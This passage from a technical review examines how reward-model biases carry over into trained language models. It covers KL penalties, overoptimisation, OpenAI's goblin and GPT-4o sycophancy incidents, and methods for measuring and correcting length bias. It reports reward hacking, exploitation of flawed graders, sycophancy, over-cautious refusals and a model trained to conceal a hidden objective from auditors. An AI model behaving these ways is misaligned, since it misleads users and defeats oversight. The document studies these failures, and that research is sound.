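A KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 did protect the model, keeping the exploit at 0.0 per cent, but the model solved only 40.7 per cent of problems, compared with 45.4 per cent without the penalty and 38.0 per cent before training. These differences in accuracy are small relative to the variation between runs. More generally, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pull towards a few outcomes to the reward objective itself. The KL penalty only opposes that objective, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

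The KL penalty is better at preventing strange exploits than at keeping ordinary habits from becoming more frequent. If the reference policy left out a needed point in 20 per cent of answers, a policy that always left it out would have a KL divergence of only log(1/0.2), or about 1.6. If the reference policy left it out once in a million answers, the divergence would be 13.8. Language models already omit caveats, add lists and agree with the user fairly often, so a policy can do these things much more without moving far from the reference policy.

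### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. In the standard early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against those. As a policy moved away from the reference policy, its gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the two, then declined.

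For reinforcement learning, their curve has the form

gain in gold score = d · (a − b · log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and the amount of its training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back at zero when d is e times as large, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Past the peak, further training makes the policy worse, and eventually worse than the reference policy.

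Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality. The same curve fitted the results. Smaller models and models kept closer to the reference policy relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the reference policy, but it didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

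How far a policy can safely move depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive that the best possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They checked the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. When the data are the limit, ten times as many comparisons buys little: going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 11 per cent.

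Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K, the limit on KL divergence, grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6, though their full formula gives a lower value when only a fraction of the possible answers are relevant to each prompt. The policy that always leaves out the needed point has a KL divergence of 1.6. A limit suited to the amount of data would therefore be more than high enough to let a common bias carry over completely.

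These experiments also leave out an important source of bias, the people who supply preferences. The gold model supplies both the training preferences and the final measure of quality, so if it favours polished answers, polish raises the trained policy's score. The gold score declines because the smaller models fail to reproduce the gold model. When people with consistent biases supply the preferences, quality could start to fall earlier than the gold-score curve suggests, and their ratings might not show it.

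Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors, meaning errors that become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Suppose the reference policy writes an answer two times in a billion, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1,000 points above all the others. Raising its probability to 1 per cent adds 10 points to the average score and only about 0.14 to the KL divergence. Biases towards length or polish usually involve much smaller gaps in score, so this is more of a danger with rare, extremely overrated answers than with stylistic habits.

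### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces a verbal habit in the company's deployed models to a particular reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and the company investigated again.

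The goblin mentions were concentrated in responses to users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation) asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with the personality as without it. The playful prompt could produce some of this difference without any fault in training.

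OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

This measures the reward directly, but it doesn't compare counterfactual pairs, because answers to the same task differ in many ways. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in general, which is what the reward was meant to encourage. The percentage counts datasets and doesn't measure the size of the effect, so one can't use it in the formula to calculate how many goblins to expect.

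The habit also appeared where this reward did not apply. OpenAI found that creature mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The formula for the optimal policy treats each prompt separately, so under that formula the reward would not change answers given without the Nerdy prompt. But a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes goblins more likely in one setting can make them more likely in another. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred this way. The parallel rise fits that explanation, but it would also fit if some other part of training favoured creatures under every prompt. A training run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI's account doesn't include such a run.

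A bias can also pass to a later model when developers reuse model outputs as training data. The reward makes a verbal tic more common in a model's answers, developers use some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate given answers), and the next model learns the tic. The tic can then persist after the reward is removed. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The search also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

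OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained creature words, which may have caused the increase, but OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained on filtered data that would test this.

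The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it relied on an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless clearly relevant (reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). Such an instruction suppresses the habit without removing what the model has learned.

### Does a habit stay where it was rewarded?

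To study the goblin case, Zhao, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on answers that mentioned goblins. They used one system prompt during training and then tested the models under others as well. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0 per cent of answers under that prompt and 39.4 per cent under the others. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 60.1 and 50.5 per cent.

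Training the habit under a playful mentor's prompt, which resembles Nerdy more closely, mostly confined it to that prompt, where its rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because a common behaviour and a rare one can rise by the same proportion and still differ greatly in frequency. Across 120 fine-tuned models, covering four behaviours and 15 training prompts, habits tended to spread further when the model's internal state under the training prompt was close to its state with no special prompt. The correlation between the distance between these states and the habit's confinement to its training prompt was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

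Earlier training also affected how widely a habit spread. The researchers first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then taught it sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) under other prompts. The sycophancy spread more widely than it did without the goblin training, and the gap between the training prompt and the rest fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. A commercial model goes through many stages of training, so testing one stage on its own could underestimate how far a habit will spread.

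Zhao, Wu and colleagues' programming experiment is closer to OpenAI's account than the goblin models are, because it used reinforcement learning, whereas the goblin models learned by imitation. They trained a model with the flawed grader under a single prompt, and it then exploited the flaw in 41.8 to 54.7 per cent of answers under three other prompts, one of which forbade the exploit. The untrained model never did this in the same tests, so the training caused the spread. When they applied the KL penalty only to answers written without a system prompt, the exploit stayed at or below 0.2 per cent everywhere, and most of the gain in accuracy remained.

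### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's other account of this kind concerns a change in how it combined several rewards. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

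The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory increases it broadly. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

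Adding a new reward might change which kind of answer a model favours. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores an agreeable answer 0.4 lower than a frank one, and a new reward from user ratings scores it 0.6 higher. Suppose also that agreeable answers make up 20 per cent of the reference policy's output and that β is 0.1.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Agreeable answer's advantage | Agreeable answers at the optimum |
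|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −0.4 | 0.5% |
| 80% | 20% | −0.2 | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | +0.1 | 40% |

Both signals are the same in every row. A developer who tested each signal separately would learn the direction of its bias, but not how a policy trained on the mixture will behave.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly" off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It decided to launch based on the user results. Those results came from thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they overlapped with the reward that OpenAI suspects of causing the problem. If users' ratings favour agreeable answers, a model trained to give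 such answers will tend to do well in an A/B test based on ratings.

OpenAI realised by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and says it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

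There is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the change, because OpenAI could compare the two versions directly. But the rollback reversed every change at once, so it can't show which one was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no results comparing models trained with and without the thumbs ratings. Some openly available reward models do favour users' mistaken suggestions, but OpenAI's may differ. Both this case and the goblin case rest on the developer's own account, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without the rewards, training data and intermediate models.

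### A later case of reward hacking in use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report another habit in OpenAI's deployed models, calculator hacking, which they describe as a new form of reward hacking that appeared in GPT-5.1. They take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and use a grader to look for misbehaviour. They show that such an audit would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released.

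It was much less successful at predicting how common the behaviour would be in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service. These figures measure how often users encounter the behaviour. Linking it to a particular reward would also require comparing how that reward scores answers with and without the behaviour, as OpenAI did for the goblins.

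## How carry-over is measured

To measure carry-over, researchers compare a policy trained on a biased reward with the policy that the same training would have produced without the bias. Ordinary development produces only the biased policy. The reference policy, which is the model before this training, is a poor substitute for the policy trained without the bias, because training changes many things at once and a bias can carry over even if the behaviour it favours becomes rarer during training.

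### What to report

Lamparth and colleagues define two quantities for such a comparison. Let π be the policy trained on the original reward and π′ the policy trained on the same reward with the bias removed. Feature drift is the change in the average of a feature φⱼ, such as length:

Δⱼ = E_π′[φⱼ] − E_π[φⱼ].

The change in true quality Q is

ΔJ = E_π′[Q] − E_π[Q].

Each average covers the policy's own answers to a common set of prompts. The carry-over is the same difference with the opposite sign, because Δⱼ and ΔJ describe the effect of removing the bias.

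Suppose a reward model penalises length, and researchers train one policy with the penalty and one without. The figures here are invented.

| Measure | Reference policy | Trained with the bias | Trained without it | Change when the bias goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness (needed points stated correctly) | 78% | 66% | 80% | +14 points |
| Length | 160 words | 95 words | 150 words | +55 words |
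| Confidence stated in the answer | 72% | 80% | 74% | −6 points |

In this example, completeness stands for true quality, and the bias lowers it by 14 points. Comparing the biased policy with the reference policy would show a drop of only 12 points, because training without the bias would have raised completeness by 2 points. The bias also makes the policy's answers sound more confident, an effect that would not show up in a study that measured only length.

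Researchers can make all these measurements without the reward model. A program can measure length by counting words. To measure completeness, people can list the points each question needs before any training starts, and others can mark which points an answer states correctly without knowing which policy wrote it. A grader from another model family could do the marking more cheaply, once people have checked that it detects missing points. To measure confidence, researchers can ask the policy to give a percentage with each answer, then compare the percentages with how often the answers match an answer key, because a rise in confidence is harmless if accuracy rises with it.

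Training runs also differ by chance. If average confidence has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs that differ only in their random seed, four runs for each reward give a standard error of the difference of 3 × √(2/4), or about 2.1 points, and a 95 per cent margin of about 4.2. A change of 6 points exceeds that margin. With one run for each reward, the margin is 8.3 points and the same change could be noise. Lamparth and colleagues recommend margins of this kind. They count a bias as displaced if any tracked feature moves beyond its margin. This raises the risk of false alarms when there are many features, but they prefer that to missing a real displacement.

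Changes can also cancel out in an average. If a policy pads its answers to easy questions and shortens its answers to hard ones by the same total number of words, its average answer length stays the same.

### Scoring counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual pairs, such as the hedged and direct answers that Fein and colleagues compared, are the least resource-intensive test because they don't require a trained policy. Testing a thousand pairs takes two thousand reward model scores, plus the rewriting needed to create the pairs.

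The result shows whether the reward responds to the feature, but not how often the policy's answers contain it, how strongly the KL penalty constrains the policy, or which other features change along with it in the policy's own writing. The last gap is serious, and Lamparth and colleagues proved a theorem about it.

### What a fixed audit set cannot show

Suppose developers find that a reward model favours long answers. They subtract a term for length from the score and confirm on an audit set that the score no longer depends on length. The policy trained on the corrected score may be better, with no other bias affected. But another bad habit, such as overconfidence, may have replaced the long answers, or the policy could be worse because the length was useful.

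According to the theorem, no score computed on a fixed audit set can always distinguish these outcomes. This applies to accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and any combination of them, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

The proof uses an artificial case in which answers have three features: length, confidence and quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the corrected reward is confidence plus quality. Under the reference policy, the features follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Training on a weighted sum of features then shifts their averages by Σc/β, where Σ is the matrix of correlations between features in the reference policy's answers and c lists the weights. Setting the weight on length from 1 to 0 therefore changes the average of every other feature by

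−(its correlation with length) / β.

The table applies this to four reference policies, with β = 1 and correlations chosen for illustration. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated in all four.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Better answers, but more confident ones |
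| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias displaced, worse answers |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The original reward, the corrected reward, the true quality and the audit set are the same in every row, so any score computed from them is also the same and can't distinguish the four outcomes. Only the reference policy differs. If its long answers tend to be more hedged, a policy that learns to write shorter answers will also hedge less, even though nobody changed the reward for confidence.

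The theorem shows that audit scores fail for some reference policies, but it doesn't show that they fail for most or that they are useless. It also concerns an audit set that stays the same while the reference policy changes. Answers sampled from the reference policy itself contain the correlations in the table.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove a matching positive result. Researchers can identify the outcome from ΔJ and the feature drifts if they have answers from both trained policies, the true quality of those answers, and a list of the spurious features. The proof is short, and the result is close to true by definition, because the outcomes are defined by ΔJ and the drifts, which are averages over those answers. The result still establishes which measurements are enough.

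Both results assume that each prompt gets a single reply and that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective. Scores and features must be bounded, so the formal proof cuts off the far tails of the normal distributions, which doesn't change the signs in the table. Each feature must also be able to vary while the others stay fixed. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. The positive result covers only the listed features, so a bias could move to one that nobody measured.

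### Benchmark rank and the policies that result

Published comparisons already gave reasons to doubt audit scores. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, produced the weakest PPO policy. They also cite the RewardBench 2 paper, which reports that a high score on the benchmark may not carry over to PPO when the reward model and the policy come from different base models.

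The RewardBench 2 result fits the theorem well because it concerns the match between a reward model and a particular policy. Ivison and colleagues' result needs another explanation because, according to Lamparth and colleagues, the reference policy was the same throughout. One possible explanation is the size of the reward model's scores, which affects training with a KL penalty but not benchmark accuracy. The benchmark's questions may also have differed from those used to judge the policies.

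Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to test a corrected reward model on at least two reference policies from different model families, and to report the spread of its scores before and after the correction. For the test, they suggest using best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection takes the least compute of any test that uses a policy's own answers. Researchers sample N answers to each prompt from the reference policy, score them with both the original and corrected rewards, and keep the highest-scoring answer under each. They then compare the two sets of selected answers. Because both sets are drawn from the same samples, chance differences between samples largely cancel. For 1,000 prompts and N = 16, the test needs 16,000 answers and 32,000 scores but no training.

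Best-of-16 sampling is very sensitive to common habits. If the reference policy leaves out a needed point in 20 per cent of its answers and the reward always ranks those answers first, best-of-16 will select such an answer for 97 per cent of prompts. The figure falls to about 0.16 per cent if only one in 10,000 answers leaves the point out. A single round of selection can't reproduce the way reinforcement learning makes a rare answer more common over many updates.

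Selection also doesn't show whether a habit spreads to prompts where the reward never applied. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) adds a training step that could show this. The paper describes an interpretable reward model built from a rubric, with coefficients the researchers can change. For each setting of the coefficients, they use the reward model to pick one answer per prompt from a pool of candidates, then fine-tune a separate policy to imitate the chosen answers. Any other training examples are the same for every setting, so the training sets differ only in the chosen answers. The researchers also trained reward models on deliberately biased preference labels and examined the policies trained on the answers those models picked, which follows a bias from the labels through the reward model to the policy. Imitating answers from a fixed pool is still a milder form of optimisation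 than reinforcement learning.

### Training two policies

The most direct test is to train two policies with reinforcement learning from the same starting point, on the same prompts and with the same settings, changing only the bias in the reward. The difference between the two policies is an estimate of the carry-over. This requires at least two full training runs, and more to estimate how much of the difference is due to chance.

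*BiasReducer* (2026) uses this design to test a method that edits a reward model to reduce the effect of particular attributes. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, once on the original version of a reward model based on Mistral-7B and once on the edited version. They also compared the two versions in best-of-N selection. The edited version combines several corrections, so a difference between the policies would show their combined effect. Attributing the difference to one bias would require a separate run for each correction.

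Correcting a single bias can also change the spread of the reward scores. Suppose that removing the length term reduces the spread from 2.0 to 1.6. If β stays the same, the KL penalty becomes 1.25 times as strong relative to the scores. The policy will then tend to change less on every feature, which a researcher could mistake for a reduction in several biases. To separate the effect of removing the bias from the effect of the smaller spread, Lamparth and colleagues propose multiplying the corrected scores by the ratio of the original spread to the corrected one, here 1.25. A correction can also increase the spread if the removed feature had partly offset the others. Some training software rescales the scores again at each step, so researchers also need to record the spread during training.

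### Planting a bias and varying its strength

When researchers plant a bias themselves, they know what to look for and can control its strength. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted one to study how outsiders could detect that a company had trained on users' private documents. They put a rare marker into some documents and made the simulated user feedback favour answers with a distinctive pattern, such as a short run of emojis, when the marker was present.

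The experiment used 100 trained policies for each of two datasets. For half of them, the pipeline trained both the reward model and the policy on the documents, so the reward model could learn to link the marker to the pattern. The other half were controls from a pipeline without the documents.

| Measurement | Question answering | Meeting summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward for the pattern when the marker is present | 0.48 | 0.53 |
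| Rise in the pattern's log-probability in the trained policy | about 0.08 | about 0.12 |
| Exposed policies above the level that 10% of controls exceed | 67% | 60% |

A rise of 0.08 in log-probability makes the pattern about 8 per cent more likely, and a rise of 0.12 makes it about 13 per cent more likely. These effects are small, and at least a third of the exposed policies did not stand out from the controls, so a study with one exposed policy and one control could easily have missed them.

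The exposed policies had a different reward from the controls, and they also saw documents during training. When the researchers planted no patterns, however, the measured effect was centred on zero, so access to the documents alone doesn't seem to produce the result. The planted bias left the quality of the answers unchanged. On the question-answering data, their word overlap with reference answers was 0.228 with or without the bias, so a researcher who measured only quality would have missed the carry-over.

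Chen, Yuan and Kairouz divide the policy effect by the reward effect and get a "transmission ratio" of 17 to 23 per cent. They conclude that reinforcement learning weakens reward-model biases. The ratio doesn't justify such a general conclusion, because it divides a log-probability by a quantity in reward units. If a developer doubled every score and doubled β, the optimal policy would stay the same, but the ratio would halve. The experiment shows that carry-over was small in this setup, but it doesn't contradict the calculation that a modest gap in reward can determine almost every answer when β is small.

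Testing a bias at several strengths gives better evidence than comparing two, because a graded response is hard to explain by chance. In the same experiments, the effect on the policy grew steadily with the share of planted examples and disappeared when that share fell below 0.1 per cent. The choice between PPO and GRPO made no statistically significant difference.

The bias strengths tested have to fall in a range where the policy still responds to changes in strength. In the earlier example, where partial answers start at 20 per cent and β is 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 raises their share to 40 per cent, 0.2 raises it to 65 per cent, and 0.5 raises it to 97 per cent. Doubling the advantage from 0.5 to 1.0 adds less than 3 points, so researchers who tested only those two values might conclude that the strength of the bias hardly matters. Lamparth and colleagues used three strengths and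 four seeds in their experiment with a length penalty, which required twelve training runs.

Researchers can also plant a bias during training to test how far the resulting behavior spreads. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) compares models trained on a mathematics curriculum that taught them to choose option A with models trained on an unbiased curriculum. Several of the biased models also chose option A more often on MMLU, a general knowledge test they were not trained on.

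The researchers then gave the models a choice between a harmful option and honest work, and swapped the positions of the two. The swap changed how often a biased model chose the harmful option by about 84 percentage points, while the controls barely changed. Without the swap, the model could have seemed to choose the harmful option because of its content. The test applies a counterfactual pair to the policy's own behaviour. It used a single prompt, and the researchers treat it as a case study.

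### Biases that training never rewarded

The methods described so far measure behaviour that the reward favours, but a policy can also pick up related behaviour that the reward never scored. In 2025, Marks and colleagues used 52 invented reward-model biases to build a model for testing how well auditors could find a hidden objective. One bias favours writing numbers with needless decimal places, and another favours ending an answer with a film recommendation.

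In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to repeat Anthropic's work. They first trained the model on synthetic documents that described the biases as facts about reward models. They then sampled several answers to each prompt and counted how many of the applicable biases each answer exploited. For each prompt, they paired the two answers that had the highest counts with the two that had the lowest, and trained the model on these pairs using DPO.

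The researchers trained the model on 46 biases and held out 5, removing any example in which a held-out bias applied or appeared. To test the model, they wrote 100 prompts for each of 10 biases: the 5 held-out ones and 5 used in training. DPO made the model exploit both groups more. The model had read about the held-out biases, but no preference pair had rewarded it for acting on them. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model to imitate high-scoring answers, it did not generalise to the held-out biases.

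The result means a list of the features a reward favours may not cover everything the policy learns from it. But the setup makes this generalisation easy, because the documents described the biases that reward models supposedly have. Ordinary training data may include some papers about real reward-model biases, but not a large set of documents written to teach them. The "reward" was also a language model's count of biases, not a real reward model's score. A language model judged the final answers too, so the training signal and the evaluation could share some errors.

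### Tracing a habit back from deployment

Sometimes users notice a habit first, and developers then trace it back through the rewards and training data, as OpenAI did with the goblins. This can uncover a bias that nobody thought to test for. However, it usually identifies only a likely cause, and proving it would take another training run without the suspected reward or data.

If developers suspect that a learned reward caused a bias, they can also examine the human comparisons it was trained on. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a single statistic of the preference data for prompts in which the user holds a false belief. This statistic determines whether the learned reward favours agreeing with the user over correcting them. The derivation assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the preferences perfectly. With real reward models, a bias may not be traceable to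 the comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues found reward models that favoured vague answers although the annotators had not clearly taught them to.

Developers who don't know which habit to look for can compare the trained model with the model it started from. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary web text. At each position, it subtracts the starting model's raw score for every possible next word fragment from the trained model's, and lists the fragments whose scores rose most. It then counts how often each fragment appears on these lists. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

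The method would probably work less well for omissions, because a policy that leaves out warnings produces no characteristic word to search for. Human auditors also struggle with this kind of search, and Kocher and colleagues report that some teams failed to find the hidden biases in the auditing games even after tens of hours of work. Asking the model is unreliable too. After Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model to conceal its objective, it almost never revealed that objective under automated questioning, although it still exploited the biases.

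### Shared ancestry, inherited habits and biased graders

A reward model and a policy are often trained from the same base model, so they may share a preference that neither learned from the other. In that case, a correlation between what the reward model scores highly and what the policy writes is weak evidence of carry-over. Inherited preferences can also persist through reward model training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models stabilized about a third of the way through training, though the gap was smaller for reward models trained on more preference data.

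Researchers can separate the two explanations by training policies from both families on reward models from both families. If the habit depends on which reward model was used, it has carried over, but if it depends on the policy's own family, it was probably there already. The RewardBench 2 result complicates this design because training across families may work less well in general, so each combination needs its own control without the bias.

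Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can hide part of a reward model's effect on the trained model. Suppose a model writes partial answers 20 per cent of the time, and fine-tuning on answers selected by a biased reward model raises the share to 60 per cent. Developers then run reinforcement learning twice from the fine-tuned model. The share ends at 90 per cent with the bias and stays at 60 per cent without it, so the comparison gives a carry-over of 30 points. If the share would have stayed at 20 per cent without the bias in either stage, the full effect is 70 points. To measure it, researchers have to start the comparison before the fine-tuning. They also can't turn a biased policy into a control by training it further on a corrected reward, since some of the models taught to choose option A kept part of that bias throughout later training meant to remove it.

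The opposite error occurs when the fine-tuning examples came from people who had the habit themselves. The policy then has the habit before reinforcement learning begins, and researchers who compare it with the original base model would wrongly attribute the habit to the reward. Comparing two policies trained from the same fine-tuned model avoids this error, because both start with the same habit.

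A grader that shares the reward model's bias can make harm look like improvement. Suppose two policies write equally good answers, but one sounds confident in 80 per cent of them and the other in 50 per cent. A grader that adds half a point for confidence will rate the first policy 0.15 points higher on average. A second language model used as the grader may have the same bias.

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz avoided part of this problem by deleting emojis, repeated punctuation and similar patterns from each answer before a simple program scored its quality. Researchers studying formatting could remove headings and bullets from both policies' answers in the same way. Researchers can't delete brevity or an omission from an answer, so for those biases they need a list of required points or an answer key written before they see either policy's answers.

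## What happens when one bias is corrected

Developers who find a bias in a reward model usually try to remove it without changing the rest of the score. The policy then trains on whatever the corrected score still rewards, which can include other biases. Most published corrections target length, so most of the evidence about side effects comes from length corrections.

### Subtracting a penalty or a fitted curve

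The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each token:

corrected score = R(x, y) − λ · n(y)/100,

where n(y) is the number of tokens in the answer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This requires no retraining of the reward model. But the developer has to choose λ, and every token costs the same whether it belongs to padding or to a warning.

Singhal and colleagues tested a length penalty with PPO. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) later repeated the test with three language models and a different reward model. The penalised policies still declined in GPT-4's comparisons late in training. Miao and colleagues traced the remaining problem to over-cautious refusals, which a length penalty does not discourage. They showed examples of these refusals but did not compare how often penalised and unpenalised policies produced them.

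A fixed penalty assumes that score rises linearly with length. Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the relation from a set of scored answers. For each answer, they fit a local trend to the scores of answers of similar length, then subtract the trend's value at that length from the answer's score. The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length. In their own tests, accuracy on RewardBench rose by 2.9 points on average across 33 reward models. Policies trained with DPO on the calibrated scores gained about 7 to 9.5 points in length-controlled win rate, an AlpacaEval measure that adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

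Zhao and colleagues build the fit into the reward model's training. They first train an ordinary reward model, which has a length bias. They then train a small network to predict its scores from answer length alone, using a loss that rewards correlation between predictions and scores. Finally, they train the reward model on the Bradley-Terry loss plus the size of the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions, which discourages any pattern that length alone can predict. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the fitted curve is updated as the reward model changes. In all seven settings that Zhao and colleagues tested, including best-of-N, DPO and GRPO, the resulting answers were shorter and had a higher length-controlled win rate.

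### Training on counterfactual pairs

Kim and colleagues change the training data instead. They start with the pairs in which most of their length-changing rewrites reversed the reward model's preference. Suppose the model originally preferred a long answer A to a short answer B in one such pair.

1. They add a version of A rewritten to B's length, with a label that says B is better.
2. They also add pairs of equal length in which one answer has lost detail or accuracy, with a label that says the intact answer is better.

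Step 1 labels as better whichever response the reward model scores higher once the lengths match. If A is plain but complete and B is polished but incomplete, the model may score B higher for its polish, and the new label will reinforce that preference. The pairs from step 2 work against this by training the model to detect missing content when length doesn't indicate it.

The policy trained on the corrected reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent for the policy trained on the uncorrected one. The result comes from one small base model, OpenLLaMA-3B, and Kim and colleagues give no margin of error.

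### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activations. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, the activation h. Fein and colleagues record h for verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions, average each group, and subtract the concise average from the verbose one. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then remove it from every activation:

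h′ = h − α (p · h) p.

The product p · h measures how far the activation extends along p. Setting α = 1 removes the activation's component along p completely, while a smaller α removes only some of it. To correct several biases, Fein and colleagues make the bias directions perpendicular to one another and subtract the component along each in turn.

Many reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of the activation, w · h + b. The projection then changes each score by

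−α (p · h)(w · p).

This correction also penalises verbosity, but it uses the model's internal measure of verbosity instead of the token count. The factor w · p measures how much the score depends on the verbosity direction and sets the sign of the correction. If the model rewards brevity, w · p is negative and the correction raises the scores of verbose answers. The same procedure can therefore correct both an older reward model that favours long answers and a newer one that penalises them.

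In best-of-64 selection on GSM8K, the average absolute within-prompt correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Lamparth and colleagues' figures for each model show that most of the change came from DeBERTa, whose correlation fell from 0.297 to −0.005 and whose accuracy rose from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent. The four newer models had almost no within-prompt correlation to remove, and their accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less.

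The length projection also lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Fein and colleagues count this as no worse than the original, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points.

The right strength for a correction varies between models. When Fein and colleagues fully removed the directions for stated confidence in Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between the label the model favoured and its correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the same correction lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength correction left it at 0.35.

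Fein and colleagues could not use projection to reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other problem. They conclude that agreement lies along the same directions in the activations as signals the reward model needs.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

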